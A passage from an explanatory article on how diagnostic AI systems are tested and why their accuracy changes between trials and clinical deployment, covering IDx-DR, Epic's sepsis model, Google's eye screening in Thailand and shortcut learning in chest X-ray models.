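A detector with a true sensitivity of 85% would almost certainly pass the first trial and fail the second. This is partly because the second trial's goal is higher. The rest of the difference comes from its having only 57 diseased participants, which makes the error margin so wide that even a detector with a true sensitivity of 90%, eight points above the goal, would usually fail.

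AEYE-DS also missed a goal in one setting and was still cleared for that setting. The main test used one photograph per eye. With two per eye, specificity was 88.6%, above the goal of 87%, but the lower bound was 85.2%, so this setting failed. The company argued that slightly low specificity only sends more people for an eye examination, and that most users would choose the simpler setting anyway. The FDA cleared the product in November 2022 with instructions that allow both settings. The argument about harm is reasonable, since an unnecessary eye examination does much less damage than a missed disease, but the company could have made it before the trial by setting a lower goal. The summary's claim that the system will not miss people with the disease is also too strong, because with two photographs per eye it missed 3 of the 57 people who had it.

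### Patients the score leaves out

Of the 892 people who completed the IDx-DR trial, 73 are missing from the main analysis. For 40 of them, the reading centre that supplied the correct answers had not completed a grading. Abràmoff and colleagues tested a worst case by assuming that the correct grade for each of the 40 was the opposite of the system's answer. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a confidence interval from 76.7% to 84.2%, which they say still excludes the 75% threshold.

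That interval looks too narrow for a group of this size. The counts that best fit 80.7% are 173 found out of 214, and their exact lower bound is very close to 75%, so the worst case may be borderline between a pass and a fail. The FDA's summary gives the same percentages but describes the calculation differently, with 35 people missing gradings and all of them assumed to have the disease.

IDx-DR gave no result for the other 33 because their photographs were too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. Counting those 10 as misses lowers sensitivity to 173 of 208, or 83.2%. Counting all 33 as alerts raises sensitivity to 88.0% and lowers specificity to 86.3%. Treating them as alerts better fits the product's instructions, under which clinics should retest or refer anyone who gets no result. If a clinic sends these patients home instead, the lower sensitivity applies.

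Poor images can be much more common outside a trial. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, used the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. It gave a diagnosis for only 63.4% of them. Staff could not take usable pictures of 10.5%, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%. When the researchers included these patients, sensitivity and specificity both fell at every stage of the disease. The conditions were harder than in the American trial, where staff could retake photographs and used eye drops to widen the pupils of nearly a quarter of participants. The German team did neither, to imitate a busy practice. Studies more commonly exclude patients with poor images before calculating accuracy. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*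 excluded 209 of 1,350 patients for this reason.

A protocol can specify in advance how to count ungradable results. The AEYE-DS protocol included a second analysis that counted each one as a miss if the person had the disease and as a false alarm if not. The trial of iPredict-DR, a similar product that the FDA cleared in July 2026, counted people as diseased if their reference photographs were ungradable, so a negative result from the software was an error. It excluded these people only if the software also gave no result. The software detected 184 of the 215 people counted as diseased, or 85.6%, with a confidence interval from 80.3% to 89.7%. The registered threshold was 80%, according to Syfrah, a website that carries a copy of the trial's registration. If the lower bound of the interval had to meet that threshold, the software would have failed with one more miss.

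### From 97% in the laboratory to 87% in the clinic

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had achieved 97% sensitivity on a laboratory collection of images. A system with a true sensitivity of 97% would almost never find as few as 173 of 198 cases, so chance does not explain the fall to 87%.

Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons why sensitivity was lower in the trial than in the laboratory. First, the laboratory experts who set the correct answers looked at the same flat photographs as the software, while the trial's experts had stereo photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina and showed swelling that leaves no other sign in a flat picture. Second, experienced photographers took the trial's reference images, while clinic staff with four hours of training took the ones for the software. Third, the trial recruited patients as they came, which reduces the bias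 that arises when researchers choose the images. Some of the drop probably arose because the laboratory figure was too high, since the laboratory test could not count disease that its experts could not see.

The confidence bound in the IDx-DR trial may not hold for a different group of patients. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, states that a similar bound holds only if later cases come from the same population as the ones used to calculate it and the developers fixed the model before looking at the labels. Partway through the IDx-DR trial, the statistician activated a planned search for patients with high blood sugar to find enough people with the disease. This supplied 101 of the 198 diseased participants. The analysis corrected specificity for the change but not sensitivity. Severe disease is easier to detect (the system found all 16 of the most advanced cases), so sensitivity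 could be lower in a clinic where most cases are mild.

The trial met the other condition well, because the company could neither improve the system during the test nor stop when the score looked good. A contractor locked the system, did all the maintenance, and held the images and results, and nobody analysed the results partway through. Later versions have weaker evidence in this respect. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* describes a test of an updated version on 850 participants from the same trial, whose results the company had already seen.

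### Repeated patients and small groups

The binomial formula assumes that each case brings new information. Two eyes of the same person often have the same disease and the same cloudy lens, so an error on one makes an error on the other more likely. For groups of m related cases, a common correction is:

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how strongly errors are correlated within a group, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 400 eyes from 200 people and a ρ of 0.6, the test provides as much information as 250 independent cases. If the analyst uses 400, the lower bound will be too high and a weak system will pass too often. The FDA's rules for this type of eye software therefore forbid assuming, without adequate justification, that samples from the same patient are independent.

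A smaller study of IDx-DR shows how misleading it can be to count repeat tests of the same people as independent results. Operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and the software's results agreed for 99.6% of the 235 usable sets of images. If these were 235 independent results, the lower bound on agreement would be about 98%. But 23 of the 24 people got the same answer every time, so the lower bound on the share of patients who get a stable answer is only 82%.

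Tests of language models have the same problem. Ahuja ran every task three times on the same input, which helps show whether the output is stable but adds little evidence about accuracy on new documents. Several items from one document may also all be wrong because the model misread one sentence. The 71 items per configuration therefore provide less evidence than 71 independent items would.

Even a large trial can give imprecise results for small groups. IDx-DR detected 16 of the 19 people whose retinal scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina, a sensitivity of 84.2%. The interval runs from 60.4% to 96.6%, so the true figure could be excellent or unacceptable. Only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian. If the disease was as common among them as in the rest of the trial, about three had it, and even detecting all three would be compatible with a true sensitivity of 37%. Abràmoff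 and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of race on sensitivity, but with so few people in some groups, the trial could easily have missed a large difference.

A buyer can require a separate pass for each group, but every added requirement makes it more likely that a good system will be rejected. If a good system has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 59% chance of passing all five. To keep the overall chance at 90%, the system needs about a 98% chance of passing each test, which requires many more cases from the groups that are hardest to recruit.

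### When the answer key is wrong

More cases don't help if the labels are wrong. The bound closes in on the system's rate of agreement with the answer key, whether or not the key is right. For a yes-or-no task in which the key is wrong on a share e of cases, and its errors have nothing to do with the system's:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If 3% of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect system scores 97% and a system with a true accuracy of 98% scores 95.1%. No system can be expected to reach a 98% threshold on this test without gaming it, however large the test is.

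Errors in the answer key lower measured sensitivity more when the disease is rare. If 500 of 10,000 people have a disease and the key wrongly marks 1% of the healthy people as diseased, it lists 95 false cases alongside the 500 real ones. A perfect system finds the 500 and clears the 95, so its measured sensitivity is 500 ÷ 595, or 84%.

Medical labels often have errors of this size or larger. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* reports agreement scores of 0.50 to 0.78 for six eye doctors who graded retinal images, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Even good methods can disagree about who is ill. In the IDx-DR trial, expert readers using photographs instead of scans identified only 6 of the 19 people with central swelling.

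The choice of grading standard can matter more than sampling error. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, describes a Dutch study that compared IDx-DR with specialists' grades under two sets of criteria. The system's sensitivity for disease that needs a referral was 91% under one set and 68% under the other. With a threshold of 85%, it would have passed under the first set and failed by 17 points under the second.

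An error in the answer key does the most damage when a system makes the same error, as one model did in a case that Ahuja found. The task was to classify a financial client under EU rules. The client's figures were below every legal size threshold, but the key recorded them as meeting the thresholds. An acceptance test based on that case would have scored this model above the two that applied the rule correctly.

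Ahuja had tried hard to prevent errors in the answer key. For four of the six tasks, including this one, a program chose the correct values first and then wrote the documents around them, so nobody could misread a document while preparing the key. Two separate programs calculated the statistics, and an audit traced every number in the paper to a verified result. These checks all passed even though the key was wrong, because they tested the arithmetic but not the key. Ahuja found the mistake only by investigating a result that looked implausible.

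Ahuja now recalculates the answers from the finished documents wherever a calculation can settle them. Answers that depend on legal judgement have no such independent check, and Ahuja acknowledges that the risk remains.

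## Why accuracy changes between test and deployment

A confidence bound allows for chance in the test sample but not for a change in the cases. Such a change was probably part of why IDx-DR's sensitivity fell from 97% in the laboratory to 87% in clinics.

Accuracy is an average over a population of cases, so it depends on the population as well as on the model. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write the true error rate of a model f as an expected value:

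error of f on D = E[1 if f(x) ≠ y, otherwise 0], for cases (x, y) from D

Here D is the distribution of cases, x is an input, y is its correct answer and f(x) is the model's answer. True accuracy is 1 minus this error. A test set drawn from D estimates accuracy only for D.

Suppose a model that reads X-rays is right on 97% of easy images and 70% of hard ones. At the test hospital, 10% of the images are hard, so accuracy is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 70% = 94.3%. At a hospital with more complicated patients, 40% of the images are hard, so accuracy falls to 0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 70% = 86.2%, even though the model is just as good at each kind of image. If the acceptance threshold is 90%, the model passes only where fewer than about 26% of the images are hard.

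The mix of cases also matters for a widely used model from Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many American hospitals. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of one health system. The AUROC was 0.89 overall, but it was 0.92 for the 68% of visits in which the patient went home from the emergency department, and 0.75 for patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital. A hospital that mainly wants warnings about the patients it admits would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy if it relied on the overall figure.

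### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift can affect the inputs, the frequencies of the classes, or the relation between an input and its correct answer.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the distribution of labels for a given input the same (*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, 2020). For example, a hospital may have older patients than the hospital where the model was tested, while a 75-year-old with given symptoms and blood results is equally likely to be ill in both places. Accuracy falls if the new hospital has more of the kinds of patients the model often gets wrong, and it can rise if the hospital has fewer.

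Class frequencies change when software moves from a specialist clinic to general screening. In the pure form of this, label shift, the sick look just as they did before and so do the healthy, but fewer people are sick. Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same. The share of alarms that are right does not:

share of alarms that are right = prevalence × sensitivity ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

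Here is a system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, used on 10,000 people in each setting:

| | 50% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people found | 4,500 of 5,000 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 94.7% | 15.4% |

Accuracy goes up, because almost everybody in the second group is healthy and the system is slightly better at recognising healthy people. But five in six alarms are now false. Developers often put similar numbers of sick and healthy people in a test set, because a random sample would contain too few sick people. A clinic that buys the system therefore has to recalculate how reliable the alarms are, using the prevalence among its own patients.

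Concept shift occurs when the same input has a different correct answer in the new setting. A change in definition alone can cause it. Dutta and colleagues compared the same sepsis predictions with three established definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under a definition based on US Medicare's rules for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the research definition on which the hospitals had trained the model, and 0.85 under a definition for public-health surveillance. The number of visits with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. As with the two grading standards for IDx-DR, the choice of definition could decide whether the model passes.

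The relation can also differ between departments of one hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Part of that gap could come from differences in patient numbers, because associations are harder to detect in a small group. But in some departments, white blood cell counts, a routine sign of infection, did not distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it. A model that learned to rely on these counts elsewhere would do worse in those departments.

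Most real shifts combine a change in prevalence with other changes in the patients. In Dutta and colleagues' data, only 0.1% of the less urgent emergency patients had sepsis, and the AUROC among them was 0.95. Among those who needed immediate care, 18.2% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.74. If only the prevalence had differed, the AUROC would have been the same in both groups. The very ill patients without sepsis probably resemble sepsis patients more closely, so the formula above would give the wrong answer for the immediate-care group if the hospital used the sensitivity and specificity measured on all patients.

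### A limit on the error, and why it rarely helps

Theorists have tried to put a ceiling on the error that a shift can cause. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a yes-or-no classifier h from a family H of possible classifiers, for instance all the classifiers that one neural network could become through training. The population in the test is the source, S, and the population in use is the target, T. In words, the error on the target is at most the error on the source, plus a measure of how different the two populations can look to classifiers in the family, plus the combined error of the best single classifier for both populations. In symbols:

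ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(S, T) + λ

*KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) gives the distance as:

d(S, T) = sup over h₁, h₂ in H of |Pr_S[h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)] − Pr_T[h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)]|

For each pair of classifiers in the family, the rate at which the two disagree may differ between the two populations, and d is the largest such difference. Some papers, including *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), define the distance as twice this value and therefore write ½d. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that any classifier in the family can reach.

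To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + Pr_T[h ≠ h*]. By the definition of d, the probability that h and h* disagree is at most d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which has probability at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

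The bound can be too loose to be useful. For example, a hospital might buy a new scanner whose images are slightly brighter. A flexible family of classifiers includes one that labels every image "no" and one that labels an image "yes" whenever it is bright. The two agree on every old image but disagree on every new one, so the distance d is 1. The bound then allows an error rate of over 100%, even if the hospital's actual classifier doesn't use brightness and works as well as before. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* adds that the distance is hard to estimate, because it requires a search for the pair of classifiers whose rate of disagreement changes most.

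The other obstacle is λ. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) explains that nobody can estimate it without target labels, so users of the bound assume it is small. That assumption can be badly wrong under concept shift. If two hospitals have identical patients but give opposite diagnoses to 20% of them, every classifier is wrong about each of those patients at one of the hospitals, so λ is at least 0.20. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that all the bounds it reviews contain a source error, a distance and a term that nobody can estimate.

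The bound is still useful for showing what accuracy in deployment depends on. A system that passes its test will keep its accuracy if the new population is similar to the test population and the same inputs still have the same correct answers. The hospital can check the first condition with unlabelled data, but it needs labels to check the second.

### A new ImageNet test set

Recht and colleagues measured the effect of a shift about as small as anyone could arrange. They built a second test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs on which developers of image classifiers had competed for almost a decade. Following the original procedure, they took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid workers on the same platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, to check them under nearly the same instructions. They then ran existing models on 10,000 of the new images.

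Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the old one. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so it would have passed an 80% acceptance threshold on the old set and missed it by almost 8 points on the new one. The drop is too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is at most about 1 point.

The obvious suspect was years of tuning. Developers had compared their models on the old test set again and again, and may have ended up with models that suited those particular images. That should have hurt the newest models most, since they came after the most tuning. But the ranking of the models barely changed, and a straight line fitted the results well:

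new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A slope above 1 means that each one-point gain on the old test came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new test. Recht and colleagues conclude that tuning to the old test is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy, though they cannot exclude a form of tuning that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

They suspect the choice of images instead. At least ten workers had looked at each candidate image and decided whether it showed the object in question. The researchers used the share who said yes to put together three versions of the test set, and removed wrongly labelled images from each by hand:

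| How they chose images | Average share of workers who said yes | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Any image with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Those with the highest share | 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of the selection rule therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the gap between the best convolutional network and one of the weakest. The matched version was surprisingly harder than the original, given that workers had accepted the original images at about the same rate, 71%. Noise in the votes may be part of the reason. With about ten votes per image, some hard images get a high acceptance rate by luck, and if the candidate pool contains more hard images than the original set, matching on the votes lets in too many of them.

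Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of why the ranking survives, which they don't present as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. Then:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With μ at 0 and σ at 1, classifiers with skills of 1.5 and 1.0 score 86% and 76%. If μ rises to 0.5, they score 76% and 64%. The better classifier stays ahead and loses about 10 percentage points, while the other loses about 12.

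### When accuracy moves together, and when it doesn't

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern across a wide range of models and shifts. Models that were more accurate on the original kind of data were also more accurate on the shifted kind, in tasks that included classifying satellite images and identifying wild animals. The relation held across model designs, amounts of training data and training times, and was tighter than existing theory suggested.

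This helps a buyer choose between two models, because the one that scores higher on the test will probably also be more accurate in use. It is much less helpful for deciding whether that model is good enough. On ImageNet, the best models scored about 11 points lower on new images than on the original test, and nobody could have known that before labelling the new images. A hospital that wants to know how much accuracy will change on its own cases has to label some of them, and it can then use those to measure the model directly.

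The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues themselves found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions of small photographs and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) follows saved versions of a model through training. The model gradually improved on familiar data, but its performance on shifted data did not follow the same course. Someone who picked the version with the best ordinary test score could have missed one that did better on the shifted data. Models can also break the pattern if they rely on shortcut features, which go with the right answer only in the test data.

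### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital usually has thousands of unlabelled cases before it has a hundred labelled ones, so estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence would be convenient. Many classifiers give a probability that each answer is right. If these probabilities are calibrated, so that answers given at 70% are right 70% of the time, the average confidence equals the expected accuracy. A calibrated model that answers 600 cases at 95% confidence and 400 at 70% should be right on 85% of them (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70%).

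This depends entirely on the model staying calibrated after the shift. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that nobody can check this without labels. They describe earlier estimates as accurate on average but far too optimistic for a sizeable share of shifts. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* gives an example of misleading confidence. Perplexity is high when a model gives little probability to the right answers. On familiar data, it fell as the model's F1 score rose, with a correlation of −0.94. On shifted data, the most accurate version had one of the highest perplexities. The paper links this to rising confidence, which extends to the model's wrong answers.

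Any method of estimating accuracy without labels needs an assumption about the right answers. The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 depending on which of the three definitions of sepsis was used, but the patients, their records and the model's scores were the same each time. A method that uses only this information must give the same estimate for all three. More generally, the same unlabelled cases and outputs are compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%, depending on the right answers, so the assumption has to rule out most of that range.

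Label shift is a case where an assumption gets a lot done. If sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, the hospital can work out the prevalence from how often the alarm goes off:

prevalence = (share of people with an alarm − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity raises alarms for 5.85% of people, the implied prevalence is (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 1%, and about 15% of alarms are correct. But if prevalence is 1% and specificity has fallen to 90% because the new scanner produces more artefacts, the system raises alarms for 10.8% of people. The hospital, still assuming 95% specificity, calculates a prevalence of 6.8% and concludes that 57% of alarms are correct. The true figure is 8%, but the hospital could not discover the mistake from the unlabelled data.

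Rosenfeld and Garg use a weaker assumption. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on the source data and disagree with it as much as possible on the target data. They assume that the critic's disagreement with the model rises from source to target by at least as much as the model's error does. The target error is then at most the source error plus the rise in disagreement. For example, suppose a model is wrong on 8% of source cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source cases and 15% of target cases. The target error is at most 8 + 12 = 20%, plus an allowance for sampling error. Across a wide range of benchmarks, the method gave valid bounds that were low enough to be informative.

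The paper's title includes the word "almost" because the result depends on an assumption about the critic. Developers train the critic on a substitute for disagreement that is easier to optimise. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that the best critic by that substitute need not be the one that disagrees most. A critic that finds too little disagreement produces an error ceiling that is too low, which gives a false sense of safety.

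Other methods use signals that tend to correlate with accuracy. One runs several separately trained models on the unlabelled cases and counts how often they agree. The theory behind this method requires calibrated models, and *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods of this kind, found poor calibration on two shifted image sets. Agreement still ranked the models well, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. But a method can rank every model correctly and still overestimate each one's accuracy by 20 points, so a good ranking is not enough to decide whether a model meets an acceptance threshold.

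Checking whether new inputs look familiar is even less reliable. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) used radar images and 50 trained copies of a model for each of four data sets, and compared each copy's accuracy with the share of inputs that resembled the training data. Only one data set had a statistically significant correlation, and it was weak, at 0.30 to 0.36. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs may be a good reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that accuracy has held up.

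### Epic's sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals used the first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

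Epic's own documents report an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, but it was 0.63 among Michigan Medicine patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model issued alerts for 6,971 hospital stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. It flagged just 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

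Much of the difference came from how sepsis was defined and timed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. A buyer who read only the AUROC could not have seen this difference. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors were already treating. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differ over the definition and timing of sepsis.

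Epic replied that the researchers had not first tuned the model to the hospital, and that their decision threshold was low, which suited a team willing to accept more false alerts to catch more cases. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed even more cases, and it could not have changed the AUROC. Results at other hospitals also varied. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version.

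Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it in live use through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. To compare them fairly, the researchers set the decision threshold at each site so that the model found 60% of sepsis cases:

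| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Decision threshold needed (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alerts that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. The first, run silently on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, agree with the outside results this time. But the sites still differ a great deal, even after local tuning. A threshold of 14 in Michigan catches as large a share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different sensitivity. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis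 is less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

The researchers suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is harder to predict. The specialist centres in Michigan and Oregon have more hospital-acquired cases, which correspond to the hard cases in the X-ray example.

The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour before a blood count was available. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice, because the model's scores are unreliable until then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. If they count as misses, the model's sensitivity there drops from 60% to about 42%.

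Live use can also affect the labels used to score a model. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. The model would then seem to have predicted a label it had helped to cause. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this but note, in the model's favour, that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched versions.

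### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had a different problem in Thailand, where it stayed accurate but many patients left without a result. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and a result could take ten weeks. The software had been more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

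For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses over eight months at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. They studied how the clinics worked, alongside a separate study that measured accuracy, and found that the software required better images than the clinics could reliably take. To protect its accuracy, the software rejected poor photographs. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images.

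When the system rejected an image, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The internet connection also slowed screening. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse said the clinic had managed only ten patients in its first two hours. A laboratory accuracy test would not have revealed these problems, because it starts with images already taken and uploaded.

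Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team responded by having eye specialists review each rejected image alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral, which spared some patients the journey. This improved the service without changing the model, but it used some of the specialist time that the software was supposed to save.

Two years later, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported the system's accuracy on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. For disease that threatens sight, the software had 94.7% accuracy, 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity. The specialists had almost the same specificity but only 84.8% sensitivity, so the software would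 pass a test against human performance. The programme nevertheless referred 2,412 of the patients (31.5%), including people with unreadable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease. A clinic has to plan its specialist appointments around the number of referrals, which it cannot calculate from the sensitivity and specificity.

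## Models that pass by relying on quirks of the test data

Some diagnostic models do badly at a new hospital because they never properly learned to recognise the disease. Training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, including one that just happens to correlate with it in the data at hand. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The same shortcut also raises the model's score on a test set from the same source.

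Suppose half the X-rays in a test set show pneumonia, and the ward with the sickest patients has a scanner that prints a small letter in the corner. A model that relies on the lungs is right on 85% of the images, while one that predicts pneumonia whenever the letter appears is right on 95%. If the acceptance threshold is 90%, only the letter model passes. At a hospital where the letter is unrelated to illness, the lung model is still right on 85% of images, but the letter model's accuracy falls to 50%.

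Nobody has cheated. Keeping the test images out of training doesn't prevent the problem, because the letter predicts pneumonia just as well in new images from the same hospital as in the training images.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found something close to this in real data. They trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new images from both and on images from a third hospital network, in Indiana:

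| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model did much better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH images. The AUROC compares random pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. At these rates, the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH in about 74% of pairs. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of those pairs right without examining the lungs. In another 24.5% or so, both patients come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of them right. That makes an AUROC of about 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this ranking.

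A separate network trained to identify the hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

This doesn't prove that the pneumonia model used the hospital as a clue, so Zech and colleagues ran an experiment. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia but a different split between the hospitals, and trained a new model on each group:

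| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored on test images from the hospitals it was trained on, but its score on Indiana's images did not improve. The same thing happened when NIH had the higher rate of pneumonia. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its figures are rough, and we can be less certain that relying on the hospital made the model worse there.

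The original two-hospital model did at least as well in Indiana as models trained on one hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. Pooling the data may well have produced a better model, but it also inflated the test score. The model would have passed an acceptance threshold of 0.90, even though it scored well below that at every individual hospital. Scoring each hospital separately would have revealed the problem.

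Testing within one hospital doesn't fully solve the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency X-rays from ward X-rays every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they went through images by hand.

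### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many research groups reported that their models could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt typical versions of these models and tested them on images from other sources.

The usual way of collecting data made shortcuts almost unavoidable. All the COVID-19 cases came from a collection of 408 images gathered from scientific publications and websites, while nearly all the images without COVID-19 came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the lettering or an arrow drawn for a journal figure, therefore predicted COVID-19 almost perfectly.

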